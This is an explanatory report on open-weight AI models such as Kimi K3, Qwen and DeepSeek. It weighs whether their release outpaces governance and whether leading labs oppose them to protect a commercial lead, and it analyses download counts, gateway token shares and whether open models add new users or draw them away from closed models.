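# Open-weight AI models near the frontier: whether they spread faster than governance, and whether leading labs resist them to protect a lead

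## The two claims and the terms they use

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify, whether or not the developer also publishes the data and code behind it. Examples include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi and DeepSeek's models. Closed models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are available only through services that their developers control. The most capable models are closed, but some developers, most of them Chinese, now publish the weights of models that trail the best closed ones by a matter of months. Some people argue that this puts powerful AI into wide use before safety work and law are ready for it. Others answer that the labs giving this warning are defending the profits of being first.

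### What weights are and what a user can do with them

A language model is a very long calculation. Text goes in as numbers, a computer multiplies and adds them in a fixed pattern, and a prediction of the next word comes out. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers it multiplies by. They start out random, and training adjusts them repeatedly until the predictions are good. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) describes a family of models, the largest of which had 65 billion weights. Meta trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026).

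Training a large model is very expensive, but anyone with a copy of the resulting file has what the training produced. *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better*, by Katie Steen-James (Open Source Initiative, 2026), explains that they can run the model on local machines for the price of hardware and electricity, hire an outside company to host it, or fine-tune it, which means continuing the training on their own data to change the model's behaviour.

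A closed service runs on computers under the developer's control, so every request and answer passes through the developer. Anthropic, for instance, automatically screens requests for signs of hacking or biological-weapons work and can shut down accounts, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review. A downloaded copy has no such filter, and nobody can revoke it. It keeps the refusals that the developer trained into the model, but Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that users can fine-tune these away with little cost or effort, and that well-meaning users sometimes weaken them by accident. Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026) recounts how a US export-control order forced Anthropic to take its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models offline in June 2026. A developer could not do the same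 with weights it had already published.

Not everyone who can download a model can run it. *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, from the software-industry analysts at RedMonk, calls Kimi K3 impractical to run locally because of its size. Most people who use a model that large will presumably reach it through a hosting company, which can filter the requests it receives but not those sent to other hosts.

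### Why "open-weight" is not "open source"

The main components of a model are the training data, the weights, and the code that prepared the data and ran the training. An open-weight release contains the weights. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, considers a model open source only if its developer also releases the training code and either the data or a detailed account of how the data was built. Otherwise users can't fully exercise the four freedoms that define open-source software, which are to use, study, modify and share it without asking permission.

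Open-weight models differ most from fully open ones in how well researchers can study them. Olmo, a language model from the research institute Ai2, comes with its full training data and with saved copies from different stages of training. Researchers used these to add new information to the data and watch how the model memorised or forgot it, which nobody can do with the finished weights alone. James Landay of Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, calls releasing only the weights "open distribution". Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, gives Nvidia's Nemotron models as an example of a case in between, since they come with a good part of their training data but not all of it.

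Licences are another difference. Some open-weight models carry the same permissive licences as open-source software. Others come with conditions that, in Lambert's view, disqualify them from the name. Kimi K3's licence requires a separate agreement from companies that sell access to the model and earn more than $20 million, and GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, requires a security review above $10 billion. Such terms may have little effect. Courts have tested few of them, and RedMonk adds that the law hasn't settled whether copyright covers weights. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models anyway. Özcan and colleagues cite this case to argue that the main concern should be access to the weights, not the licence.

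The dispute over safety and competition is therefore about the weights. Many of the people quoted below, especially in 2023, said "open source" when they meant open weights.

### Lag, adoption and governance

A frontier-adjacent model matches what the best closed models could do some months earlier. Kimi K3, for example, scored below the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI and about level with their immediate predecessors on a composite index of benchmarks that RedMonk cites. The capability lag is the time between a closed model's release and that of an open-weight model of equal measured ability.

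The preparation window is the time defenders and regulators have between a capability appearing in closed models and appearing in open weights. It is close to the capability lag but can be longer, since a lab may finish a model and hold it back. Anthropic held Mythos back from public release because it feared attackers would use it to find and exploit software flaws.

Adoption means actual use. Nobody can observe all of it, especially when people can copy a model's files freely, so researchers rely on proxies such as downloads, derivative models, tokens processed, spending, and number of users. A common proxy is token share, the fraction of all tokens (units of text) on a platform that a given group of models processes. Different proxies can give very different results, since a single download may serve a million people or never be used.

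In this report, governance means law, testing, and developers' own safeguards. A developer can change a filter in an afternoon, while a statute usually takes years, and testing falls in between. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Irene Solaiman estimated that substantial research on a system's social effects takes several weeks to months, and sometimes years. As of July 2025, Özcan and colleagues found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when a developer should release an advanced model's weights. Companies' safety frameworks were voluntary, and Meta had just released its most advanced open models without a public assessment against its own framework.

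### Claim A: open weights outrun governance

The first claim is a chain of three steps.

1. Publishing a model's weights brings the model into wider use, sooner, than a closed release would.
2. That use grows faster than law, testing and safeguards can adapt.
3. Harm follows that a closed release would have avoided.

Every step in the argument is a comparison. The claim about adoption has to compare an open release with a closed release of the same model, and a popular chat service may well reach more people in a week than a file that only data centres can run. The claim about governance compares the speed of adoption with the speed of institutions, so it can fail either because adoption is slow or because institutions are quick. The claim about harm concerns marginal risk, meaning the harm a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. If a criminal could have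 done the same damage with last year's model, or with a closed one and a stolen account, the release added little. Even if every step holds, the argument covers only the harms of release, and the benefits could still be larger.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gives a cautious version in the company's *Our position on open-weights models* (July 2026). He writes that open-weight models potentially carry more risk than closed ones, because guardrails and monitoring are very difficult to apply to them and nobody can withdraw them after release, but that testing should decide whether the risk is in fact higher. On the opposing side, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter from companies against restrictions, agrees that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. It disagrees mainly about what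 follows, arguing that attackers will have advanced AI in any case and that defenders need models of comparable strength.

### Claim B: the leading labs are protecting a lead

The second claim also has three steps.

1. Being first is valuable.
2. Open models erode that value.
3. The leading labs therefore oppose openness.

The value in question is a first-mover advantage, a lasting gain in profit or market position that comes from being first rather than from being better later. An early and much-quoted statement of the view that open models erode this advantage came in a leaked memo by a Google researcher, which Patel and Ahmad (2023) published as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. The researcher expected open models to outcompete both Google and OpenAI. This was one employee's opinion, and Patel and Ahmad disagreed with it.

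Critics were also making the charge about motive by 2023. *Bill Gurley rails against regulatory capture in AI* (Mollman, 2023) reports a speech in which the investor said that the leading companies were spreading a negative message about open source "precisely because they know it's their biggest threat". Regulatory capture means rules that end up serving the firms they regulate, often by burdening their rivals. In a post quoted by Futurism, Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta, accused Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei of "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry". In a remark collected by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the AI researcher Andrew Ng said that companies which would rather not compete with open source were pressing governments to require licences for large models. The accusation is still made in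 *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, a Journal of Democracy essay whose subtitle describes the top AI companies as "trying to stop" a revolution that would empower the public.

The last step is true only if the labs oppose openness and do so because of their lead. Amodei denies both, and writes that Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open-weight models. The leading labs also don't all take the same position. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI signed the July letter, which left Anthropic as the only frontier lab to decline.

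Distillation, which matters to both claims, means training one model on the outputs of another. The developer puts millions of questions to the stronger model and trains the weaker one on the answers. Companies often do this with their own models. Google, for example, trains its small Gemma models on the outputs of its large Gemini models. US labs and officials accuse Chinese developers of distilling competitors' models on a large scale, in violation of those models' terms of service. RedMonk calls these accusations unsubstantiated. If they are true, distillation shortens the capability lag, which gives regulators less time to act and reduces the leading lab's advantage.

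### Motive and truth are separate questions

No step of Claim A concerns motive and no step of Claim B concerns harm, so each claim can be true or false regardless of the other. A lab may be right that open-weight models are dangerous even if it says so to protect its lead. A lab with no commercial stake could also misjudge what criminals will do with a downloaded model.

Motives are also mixed. In a March 2023 interview that Mollman quotes, Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, gave both safety and competition as reasons for keeping models closed. He expected it to become obvious within a few years that open-sourcing AI was unwise, but said that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". The critics have commercial interests too. Mollman notes that investors like Gurley stand to gain if the start-ups they fund can challenge the leaders. Nvidia sells the chips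 that open models run on. LeCun's employer had an interest in making Llama a common standard for developers, though The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future* argues that a researcher of his standing could work anywhere and probably meant what he said.

A speaker's motive affects how far to trust a statement that nobody else can check. In September 2026 Anthropic published a report calling GLM-5.3 a major cyberattack risk. Readers have reason to be wary when a company warns about a competitor's product, but GLM-5.3's weights are public, so anyone with the hardware can test the model, and the result won't depend on Anthropic's motive.

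The claims share some evidence. If open models spread very fast, that supports both the first step of Claim A and the second step of Claim B. Anyone who argues that open models are less dangerous because few people use them also weakens the case that the labs fear them.

### A short history of releases

Developers released model weights openly for years before the practice became controversial. Researchers distributed AlexNet, an image-recognition model, with its weights in 2012, and OpenAI did the same with its first GPT model in 2018. On 14 February 2019, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The company withheld the model for fear that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and abuse. Amodei was among those who signed the announcement, as was Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic. They knew that others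 could reproduce the work, but meant the delay to limit how many would do so at first and to allow time for discussion.

OpenAI then released the model in stages, publishing four sizes over nine months and looking for misuse between stages. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports some talk of misuse on public forums, mostly from people with little technical skill, and minimal evidence of actual misuse. It adds that OpenAI had no good view of what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing. Meanwhile, students at two universities had replicated the model, and one group published its version. The fear, if sincere, was largely mistaken about that model in that year. OpenAI kept its next model, GPT-3, closed.

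In February 2023 Meta released Llama to approved researchers only, under a noncommercial licence. About a week later someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and Meta lost control of the most powerful language model then publicly available. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* quotes Clark responding that a "race to the bottom" was "moving from maximal control to maximal diffusion", an early form of Claim A. Clark also said Meta was using open access to create a niche for itself, so both supporters and opponents of open release were suspected of commercial motives from the start. Meta published the next version, Llama 2, that July.

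DeepSeek's releases showed the commercial stakes of open weights. It released the weights of V3 in late December 2024 and those of R1 in January 2025. R1 was comparable to a closed model that OpenAI announced at around the same time. Nvidia lost more than half a trillion dollars in market value 33 days after the V3 release, but soon regained most of it. OpenAI returned to releasing open weights in August 2025 with gpt-oss.

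The present dispute dates from the summer of 2026, when Z.ai, Moonshot and Alibaba released several large models: GLM-5.2 in June, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max in July, and GLM-5.3 in August. Moonshot's Kimi K3, launched on 17 July, set off the dispute. Within a week, the US Treasury secretary and the White House science adviser had floated a ban on American companies using Chinese models, and the industry's open letter followed on 24 July. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after the launch because it had run out of computing capacity. The company still planned to publish the full weights by 27 July, after which other companies could run K3 on their own machines.

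## How published weights come into use, and how fast

After a developer publishes a model's weights, other people do most of the work of spreading them. They have to copy the files, shrink or adapt the model, find computers that can run it, and build it into a product. This takes far more time and money for a model the size of Kimi K3 than for one that fits on a laptop.

### From upload to product

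The developer first uploads the model's files to a public site, usually Hugging Face. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) describes Hugging Face as the primary destination for open models, though some traffic goes through other sites such as Alibaba's ModelScope. Only the developer can delay this step, as Moonshot did when it sold access to K3 before publishing the weights. Such delays are common enough that Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses the label "weights promised, not shipped" in its ranking of the ten leading models.

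Anyone can then download the files. Running the model is harder because the computer has to hold the weights in fast memory. In a common format that uses 16 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights needs about 16 gigabytes, which a good laptop has. K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, would need 5.6 terabytes.

Volunteers and companies therefore publish compressed copies. They round each weight to fewer bits, a technique called quantisation, which loses some accuracy. At 4 bits the smaller model shrinks to 4 gigabytes and will run on an ordinary laptop. K3 would still take 1.4 terabytes, more than the combined memory of eight Nvidia H200 data-centre chips.

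Other developers fine-tune the model and publish the result. Often they train only an adapter, a small file of extra weights used with the original. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) cites a Hugging Face count of more than 151,000 models built on Alibaba's Qwen, including compressed copies, with developers adding 180 to 210 a day in the first seven months of 2026. Fine-tuning takes more memory than running a model, so it is easiest with small models, and most people lack the resources to do it with one as large as K3.

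Many users never handle the files. A hosting company such as Together AI or Fireworks loads the weights onto its own or rented chips and sells access by the token, and several hosts can offer the same model. OpenRouter, a service through which customers reach models from dozens of developers, went from 78 hosts to 131 in a year, according to its *State of AI 2026* (2026). Chip supply is the main limit at this stage. When Moonshot ran short of chips after K3's launch, outside hosts could not serve the extra demand without the weights. Licence terms like K3's can further delay larger hosts.

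Competition between hosts should push prices down, because a customer who finds one too expensive can get the same model from another. But developers themselves have set some of the lowest prices. DeepSeek launched its V4 Flash model in May at $0.14 per million tokens read and $0.28 per million written. Vercel's *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume, Anthropic continues to dominate spend* (2026) puts that at between a twentieth and a fiftieth of the price of comparable Anthropic models. Vercel is a web-hosting company whose AI Gateway, like OpenRouter, passes requests from customers' applications to many models. The price difference is smaller among the most capable models. According to Mozilla, the best open model is three points behind the closed leader on a benchmark index, at 60% of the price.

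Average prices also fall when customers move to cheaper models. The average price of a token on Vercel's gateway fell 13.6% in July, and Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) attributes the entire decline to changes in which models customers chose. Kitson's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (2026) reports a further 23.2% drop in August.

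In the last step, companies build the model into their products. On Vercel's gateway they can switch models by changing one line of code, although they still have to test whether the new model does the job and decide whether it is worth the price. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, a closed model that cost more than its predecessor, accounted for only 7% of its model family's tokens at the end of its launch month. Switching can take more work outside the gateways. *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) quotes a post in which Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, wrote that coding tools and software kits still needed adapting to work with any model, and that adoption by large companies was at an early stage.

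A closed model goes straight to this last step, because its developer usually hosts it from the start. Developers of open-weight models, such as Moonshot, often host their models too, so customers may be using a model before anyone outside the company has downloaded the weights.

### What download counts show

*The ATOM Report*, published in April 2026, is the most detailed count of open-model downloads. Lambert and Brand tracked about 1,500 language models released since ChatGPT. They counted any request for a model's files on Hugging Face as a download, whether a person or a program made it. For November 2023 to early July 2025, they used monthly figures that Hugging Face gave them for six leading developers. Since then, they have run a program that records the totals for every public model each day.

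By March 2026 the cumulative total had reached 2.04 billion, six times the 339 million of a year earlier. (Lambert and Brand also give a figure of over 3 billion for all the models they track, and don't explain the difference.) The growth came disproportionately from China:

| Developers' region | Downloads by March 2025 | Downloads by March 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 97 million | 1.15 billion | 11.9 times |
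| United States | 177 million | 723 million | 4.1 times |
| Europe | 65 million | 163 million | 2.5 times |

Chinese open-weight models overtook American ones in downloads in the summer of 2025, mostly because of Qwen. By March 2026, Qwen had 942 million downloads, about twice as many as Meta's Llama.

The sixfold growth figure is probably somewhat too high, because Lambert and Brand removed unexplained spikes from the older figures but not from those after July 2025, and the older figures cover fewer developers. These differences can't account for most of the rise, however, because Qwen's total nearly tripled between September 2025 and March 2026, when the method stayed the same.

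The shift towards China also appears in data other than downloads. Chinese models were the basis for 10% of new derivatives in November 2023 and 70% in February 2026. On OpenRouter, their share of the tokens that open models processed rose from 2.8% to over 70% in 14 months, although those figures cover only the ten most-used open models each month. Llama's share there peaked at 37.4% in January 2025 and was zero by August.

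Download counts are still a poor guide to use. Programmers often set up automatic tests that download a model again whenever someone changes the code, and bots add more downloads. The counts also miss some use. A company that serves all its customers from a private copy may be counted only once, cloud providers store copies and distribute them, and Hugging Face's figures exclude downloads from ModelScope.

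Lambert and Brand acknowledge all this and argue that other usage evidence follows the same trends. That seems right for whole countries but not for individual models. The phone maker Xiaomi released its MiMo-V2-Flash model in December 2025. By January the model was processing 27.2% of open-model tokens on OpenRouter, but its Hugging Face downloads showed no comparable surge.

### Why small models dominate downloads

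About three-quarters of the downloads counted in *The ATOM Report* are of models with fewer than 10 billion weights. The most popular class, models with 7 to 9 billion weights, accounts for a third of all downloads. Six small Qwen3 models had 32.9 million downloads in February 2026, about as many as all models from OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

Memory requirements explain much of this, since millions of people own a computer that can run a small model and very few have access to one that can run K3. Small models also suit automatic tests, which only need to show that the software works, however poor the model's answers are. Lambert and Brand estimate that a model with 1.5 billion weights routinely gets 10 to 50 times as many downloads as one with 400 billion. People usually use large models through a host, and that use doesn't add to the download count.

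Claim A concerns models near the frontier, but most of the 2 billion downloads are of models far behind it. As of 23 May 2026, the most downloaded model with over 250 billion weights was DeepSeek-R1, with 24.8 million downloads, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 had 11.7 million. A Qwen model with 2 billion weights had 206.8 million. The large models' downloads can't represent millions of separate installations, because there aren't millions of machines suitable for running them. Presumably the same data centres and automated systems downloaded the files many times.

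To compare models of different sizes fairly, Lambert and Brand propose a relative adoption metric. They take a model's downloads a certain number of days after release and divide them by the downloads of the tenth-ranked model in the same size class at the same age:

relative adoption = downloads after *t* days ÷ downloads of the tenth-ranked model of that size after *t* days

A score above 1 means the model is doing better than the tenth-ranked one did. The American developers look stronger on this measure than in the totals. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored about 19 after a week and 20 after six months. Z.ai's GLM-5 also reached 20 after a month, but DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-5's predecessor, GLM-4.7, stayed below 1 throughout.

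In the reference figures, the tenth-ranked model among those with 1 to 5 billion weights had 24,000 downloads after a week, 84,000 after two weeks, 500,000 after a month and 1.5 million after two months. Large models can also start slowly. Kimi K2.5 scored 1.6 after a week and 9.6 after three months, so a count taken in launch week would have missed most of its success.

### Token shares on OpenRouter and Vercel

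Token counts reflect actual use more closely, because a model processes tokens only when a person or program sends it a request. On OpenRouter, open-weight models handled 31% of tokens in the first week of December 2025, 73% in the week of 9 November 2026 and 78% two weeks later.

Total traffic grew over the same period from 5.4 trillion tokens a week to 250 trillion. Weekly traffic to open-weight models therefore grew more than a hundredfold, from roughly 1.7 trillion tokens to 195 trillion. Closed models also grew, from about 3.7 trillion to 55 trillion, so open models didn't simply take over existing traffic, although some of their new traffic might otherwise have gone to closed models.

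Vercel's gateway had a similar rise, starting from a lower level. Vaughan-Nichols gives an open-weight share of less than 10% in December 2025. The monthly shares for 2026 come from Vercel's own reports, among them Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026), and for August from Vaughan-Nichols:

| Month in 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
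|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | under 4% |
| June | 29% | under 4% |
| July | 36% | 8.6% |
| August | 56% | 14% |

On 19 October the German technology site heise online (2026) reported that the token share had passed 70% for the first time. Constellation Research gives Vercel's single-day figures as 28.4% on 24 June and 62% on 22 August. The August figure was a record, so the monthly averages are a better guide, but they also nearly doubled between June and August.

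The spending share is much lower because open-weight tokens are cheap. Vaughan-Nichols calculates from the August figures that a closed-model token cost 7.8 times as much on average. Vercel estimates spending from list prices, so discounts don't appear. Until June nearly all the growth was in cheap tokens. In July the spending share more than doubled, and Vercel attributes over 90% of the increase to Moonshot and Z.ai, whose newest models cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's. Customers evidently used some open models for work they thought worth paying for.

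A few models can change these shares a lot. In July, open-weight models processed 36% of Vercel's tokens. DeepSeek's models accounted for about a quarter of the total, and V4 Flash alone for nearly a fifth. If DeepSeek had priced V4 Flash differently, the open-weight share might have been much lower.

In Vercel's July and August reports, the open-weight shares include only DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai, and only when these companies serve their own models. The shares exclude Qwen, gpt-oss and DeepSeek models running on another company's chips, so they understate open-weight use on the gateway. But the traffic they do count went through the developers' own services, which the developers could have offered without publishing any weights. K3 already had heavy traffic on Vercel before the date by which Moonshot had promised to publish its weights. The shares are therefore good evidence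 that customers want these models, but much weaker evidence that the models spread because their weights were published.

Token counts also don't show how many people use a model or how many tasks it completes. An AI agent, a program that calls a model repeatedly to complete a job, sends its earlier instructions and results back to the model at each step. In October the average request from an agent on OpenRouter contained 86,200 tokens, against about 3,500 for a request from a person. By November, accounts that behaved like agents used 79% of the tokens but made 21% of the requests. Much of the growth in tokens therefore comes from agents resending earlier text. Cheap models suit such repetitive work, which probably makes their share of tokens larger than their share of users.

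Neither Vercel's nor OpenRouter's gateway is a fair sample of the market. Companies choose a gateway because they want to use several models or switch between them, and they are the most likely to try a new release. The figures leave out people who use ChatGPT or Claude through its own app and companies that run a model on their own machines. Vercel and OpenRouter also have a commercial interest in showing that customers keep switching models, because customers who switch need a gateway. OpenRouter does say that it isn't the whole market.

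### The traffic that gateways don't see

Figures from individual hosts suggest that OpenRouter's data misses a large part of the traffic. Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*, reports that Fireworks was serving more than 40 trillion tokens a day to customers' customised models this autumn. That is at least 280 trillion a week, more than OpenRouter's total in its busiest weeks, and it is only part of one host's business. Together AI says its monthly traffic grew from about 30 billion tokens to more than 400 trillion in nine months.

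These numbers come from companies with something to sell, and they are hard to check. Together AI's figures would mean growth of more than 13,000 times, which suggests a tiny starting point or a change in what the company counted. Fireworks' statements are also hard to reconcile. Constellation Research reported that Fireworks was serving more than 40 trillion tokens a day in August, over 95% of them through customised models. In November the figure for customised models alone was again "more than 40 trillion", although the company said it had more than doubled since the summer. Amazon and Microsoft also host open models, but Lambert, who calls all the available measurements "incredibly imprecise", has not seen either company publish a breakdown by type of model.

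### How fast use grows

The measures differ on how much open-weight models are used, but they give a fairly clear idea of how fast use grows. Where customers can switch easily, a new model can take a large share of the traffic within weeks. DeepSeek's share of tokens on Vercel's gateway rose from less than 1% in April to 17% in May, after the release of V4. GLM-5.2 reached the gateway on 16 June, and its daily volume grew about fiftyfold in two weeks. It started from almost nothing, but by the end of the month it was the eleventh most-used model. If research on a system's social effects takes as long as Solaiman estimated, a study that began on the day of release could easily finish after the model was in wide use.

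Closed models can also be taken up quickly on gateways. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, and within four days it was receiving 22 requests on Vercel's gateway for every 100 that went to the company's established model, Opus 4.8. Fast uptake on a gateway seems to depend more on how easy it is to switch models than on whether the weights are public. That weakens the first step of Claim A, which requires an open release to spread a model sooner than a closed release would.

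The number of businesses using open-weight models is rising much more slowly than the number of tokens those models process. Ramp, a corporate spending company, found that 4.5% of its customers with AI expenses paid for platforms that host open models in January 2026, and 6.1% did in July, according to Fortune (2026). These figures would probably miss any businesses that use open models through a general cloud account. Even on Vercel's gateway, where open-weight models processed 29% of tokens in June, only about one in eight large business customers ran one that month.

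The likely reason is that heavy users switch first. Vercel's customers with between 100 and 1,000 requests a month regularly use one model on average, while those with over 10 million use 35. The second group uses far more tokens per customer, so a few of them can shift the token share in a month while most companies don't switch. The count of businesses is probably the better guide to how AI spreads through the economy. It may not be the better guide to misuse, because a small number of skilled users could do a lot of harm, and neither kind of data would identify them.

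Models also go out of use quickly. In July, 81% of tokens on Vercel's gateway went to models that hadn't been there six months earlier. Cawley (2026) reports in *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* that by November the half-life of a model on the gateway was six weeks, which presumably means that half its traffic moves elsewhere in that time. An open-weight model that has lost its traffic is usually still on Hugging Face and on an unknown number of private disks.

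## Whether open release adds users or moves them from closed models

Open-weight models can gain share because people use AI who otherwise would not, or because customers of closed models switch. Only the first speeds up adoption. The acceleration due to an open release is the difference between two totals:

acceleration = total AI use with the open release − total AI use without it

Researchers have to estimate the second total because nobody can observe it, and the estimate depends on what "without it" means. It could mean that DeepSeek never built R1, in which case R1's users would have had to pick another model or none. It could also mean that DeepSeek built R1 but offered it only through its own free app, in which case most people who use that app would have noticed no difference. Claim A is about publishing weights, so testing it requires the second comparison, but most of the available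 evidence is about the first.

Switching from closed models supports Claim B more than the first step of Claim A. When a company moves its work from Claude to a downloaded model, Anthropic loses revenue but total adoption doesn't grow. Anthropic can no longer screen the company's requests, however.

### What a rising share can hide

The open-weight share of tokens on Vercel's gateway rose from 28.4% on 24 June 2026 to 62% on 22 August, according to Constellation Research. Suppose the gateway processed 100 units of traffic on the first date. Two very different histories fit those percentages:

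| | 24 June | 22 August, if the total stayed fixed | 22 August, if closed use stayed fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | 28.4 | 62 | 116.8 |
| Closed models | 71.6 | 38 | 71.6 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 188.4 |

If total traffic stayed constant while closed models' share fell from 71.6% to 38%, closed models lost almost half their traffic. If they lost none, total traffic must have grown about 1.9-fold (71.6 ÷ 38 = 1.88).

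Absolute volumes are needed to choose between them, and Vercel publishes the monthly growth of its total. It was 29% in June and 59% in July. Multiplying each developer's share by the total gives the following traffic, with all of June's tokens set at 100:

| | June | July |
|---|---|---|
| Four open-weight developers | 29 | 57 |
| All other models | 71 | 102 |
| of which Anthropic | 32 | 47 |
| of which Google | 24 | 17 |
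| of which OpenAI | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 159 |

Traffic outside the four open-weight developers grew by about 43% in July, so open models were not just taking users from a fixed total that month. Google was the exception, with traffic down about 29%. Its share of personal-assistant work more than halved while DeepSeek's more than tripled, and some Google customers very probably switched to DeepSeek. But Google lost 7 units of traffic and DeepSeek gained about 17, so even if all of Google's lost traffic went to DeepSeek, it would explain only about two-fifths of DeepSeek's growth.

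It is less clear whether closed models kept their traffic in August. Open-weight models had a 62% share on 22 August, so closed models matched their July traffic only if the gateway's total traffic had grown by another 68%.

OpenRouter had a similar pattern in the spring. Dirac's *OSS models decisively overtook Proprietary models in market share* (2026), a tracker built on OpenRouter's published data, shows closed models' share falling from 60% in March to 40% in June, while the token counts of both groups rose. *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (2026), by the investment-research firm Sacra, reports that total volume nearly tripled over about the same months. Together these figures imply that closed models' traffic nearly doubled as they lost their majority.

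None of this proves that the open-weight traffic was new. Closed models might have grown even faster without the competition, and a company new to a gateway may previously have bought directly from OpenAI. The best test would follow the same accounts over time to see whether those that adopted Kimi K3 cut their use of Claude. Neither gateway has published a diversion ratio, which economists use to summarise such shifts. It is roughly the fraction of one product's sales that would go to a given rival if the product disappeared.

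### What happens when a new model arrives

Without account data, researchers have looked at what happens to existing models when a new one launches. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, did this for three launches on OpenRouter. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, extended the work to six. They plotted the daily tokens of the new model and its leading rivals for about 20 days before and after each launch. If rivals' traffic drops as the new model's traffic grows, customers probably switched.

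Claude 3.7 Sonnet took traffic almost one-for-one from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and hardly any from other companies' models. Google's cheap Gemini 2.0 Flash grew quickly without a visible fall in any rival. After most launches, OpenRouter's total traffic stayed on its existing trend, which suggests that none of those models added much. The exception was Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model that xAI released in August 2025. Users of the popular coding app Roo Code could run it for free. It gained a huge share of traffic within a week, the leading rivals stayed on their previous trends, and total traffic jumped.

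These six launches show that a free closed model can add a lot of use, but they can't show what an open release does, because all six models were closed. Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models' share on OpenRouter then fell from 45% in August 2025 to 25% in December, which they attribute to xAI's models. If Grok's traffic was mostly new, open models lost much of that share without losing customers, as closed models may have in 2026.

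Vercel says demand for the open-weight model Kimi K3 was "new rather than diverted", because Moonshot's older models lost only a little traffic while K3 grew to 82% of the company's tokens. That rules out customers moving from one Kimi model to another, but it doesn't show whether they came from Anthropic or Google.

Switching from closed to open models was probably less common in 2025 than it is now, because the two did different work. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study of OpenRouter traffic by OpenRouter and the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, found that roleplay, casual chat and entertainment often made up more than two-thirds of DeepSeek's tokens, while programming and technology made up over 80% of Claude's. People who spent hours in roleplay on DeepSeek were probably not paying Anthropic's prices for it before. But by July 2026, according to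 Vercel, GLM-5.2 and K3 were running a meaningful share of the agent work that closed models used to do. As open models improve, a larger share of their traffic is likely to come from customers who already had a closed model that could do the job. The models that Claim A is mainly about may therefore add less new use per token than weaker ones did.

### DeepSeek's new users

DeepSeek's chatbot provides the best evidence of people starting to use AI because of a developer that publishes its weights. Microsoft estimates AI use from telemetry, the diagnostic data that Windows computers send to the company unless their owners opt out. Misra, Wang and colleagues, in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, describe the method. They find the share of users who visit any of 19 AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, and leave out people with less than 90 minutes of computer use a month. They then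 scale the result to each country's working-age population:

AI user share = share of Microsoft users who use AI × share of people with a desktop device × an adjustment for mobile use

By this measure, the share of people in China using AI rose from 8% to 20%, or about 195 million people, after DeepSeek's launch in January 2025. The American share stayed at around 25%, even though DeepSeek's app briefly overtook ChatGPT as the top-rated free app in Apple's US store. Most Americans who tried DeepSeek seem to have been using AI already, while many users in China were apparently new to it.

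Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimates DeepSeek's market share at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia, and finds its use in Africa two to four times as high as in other regions. But in the earlier study, only 6 to 8% of working-age people in Belarus, Cuba and Russia used AI, so if market share means share of users, DeepSeek reached perhaps 3 or 4% of working-age people in each country. The estimates for Russia and China are also based on limited telemetry.

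The larger problem for Claim A, as with Vercel's figures, is that Microsoft counted visits to DeepSeek's own website and app, which the company could have run without publishing any weights. The figures omit people who ran the weights on their own machines or used them through another host.

Microsoft names several other causes of DeepSeek's spread. The chatbot was free and needed no credit card. Huawei and other Chinese companies promoted it in Africa and built it into telecom services. In China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and Belarus, restrictions keep out American services or make them hard to reach. Hardly anyone used DeepSeek where people already had good alternatives, as in Israel and South Korea.

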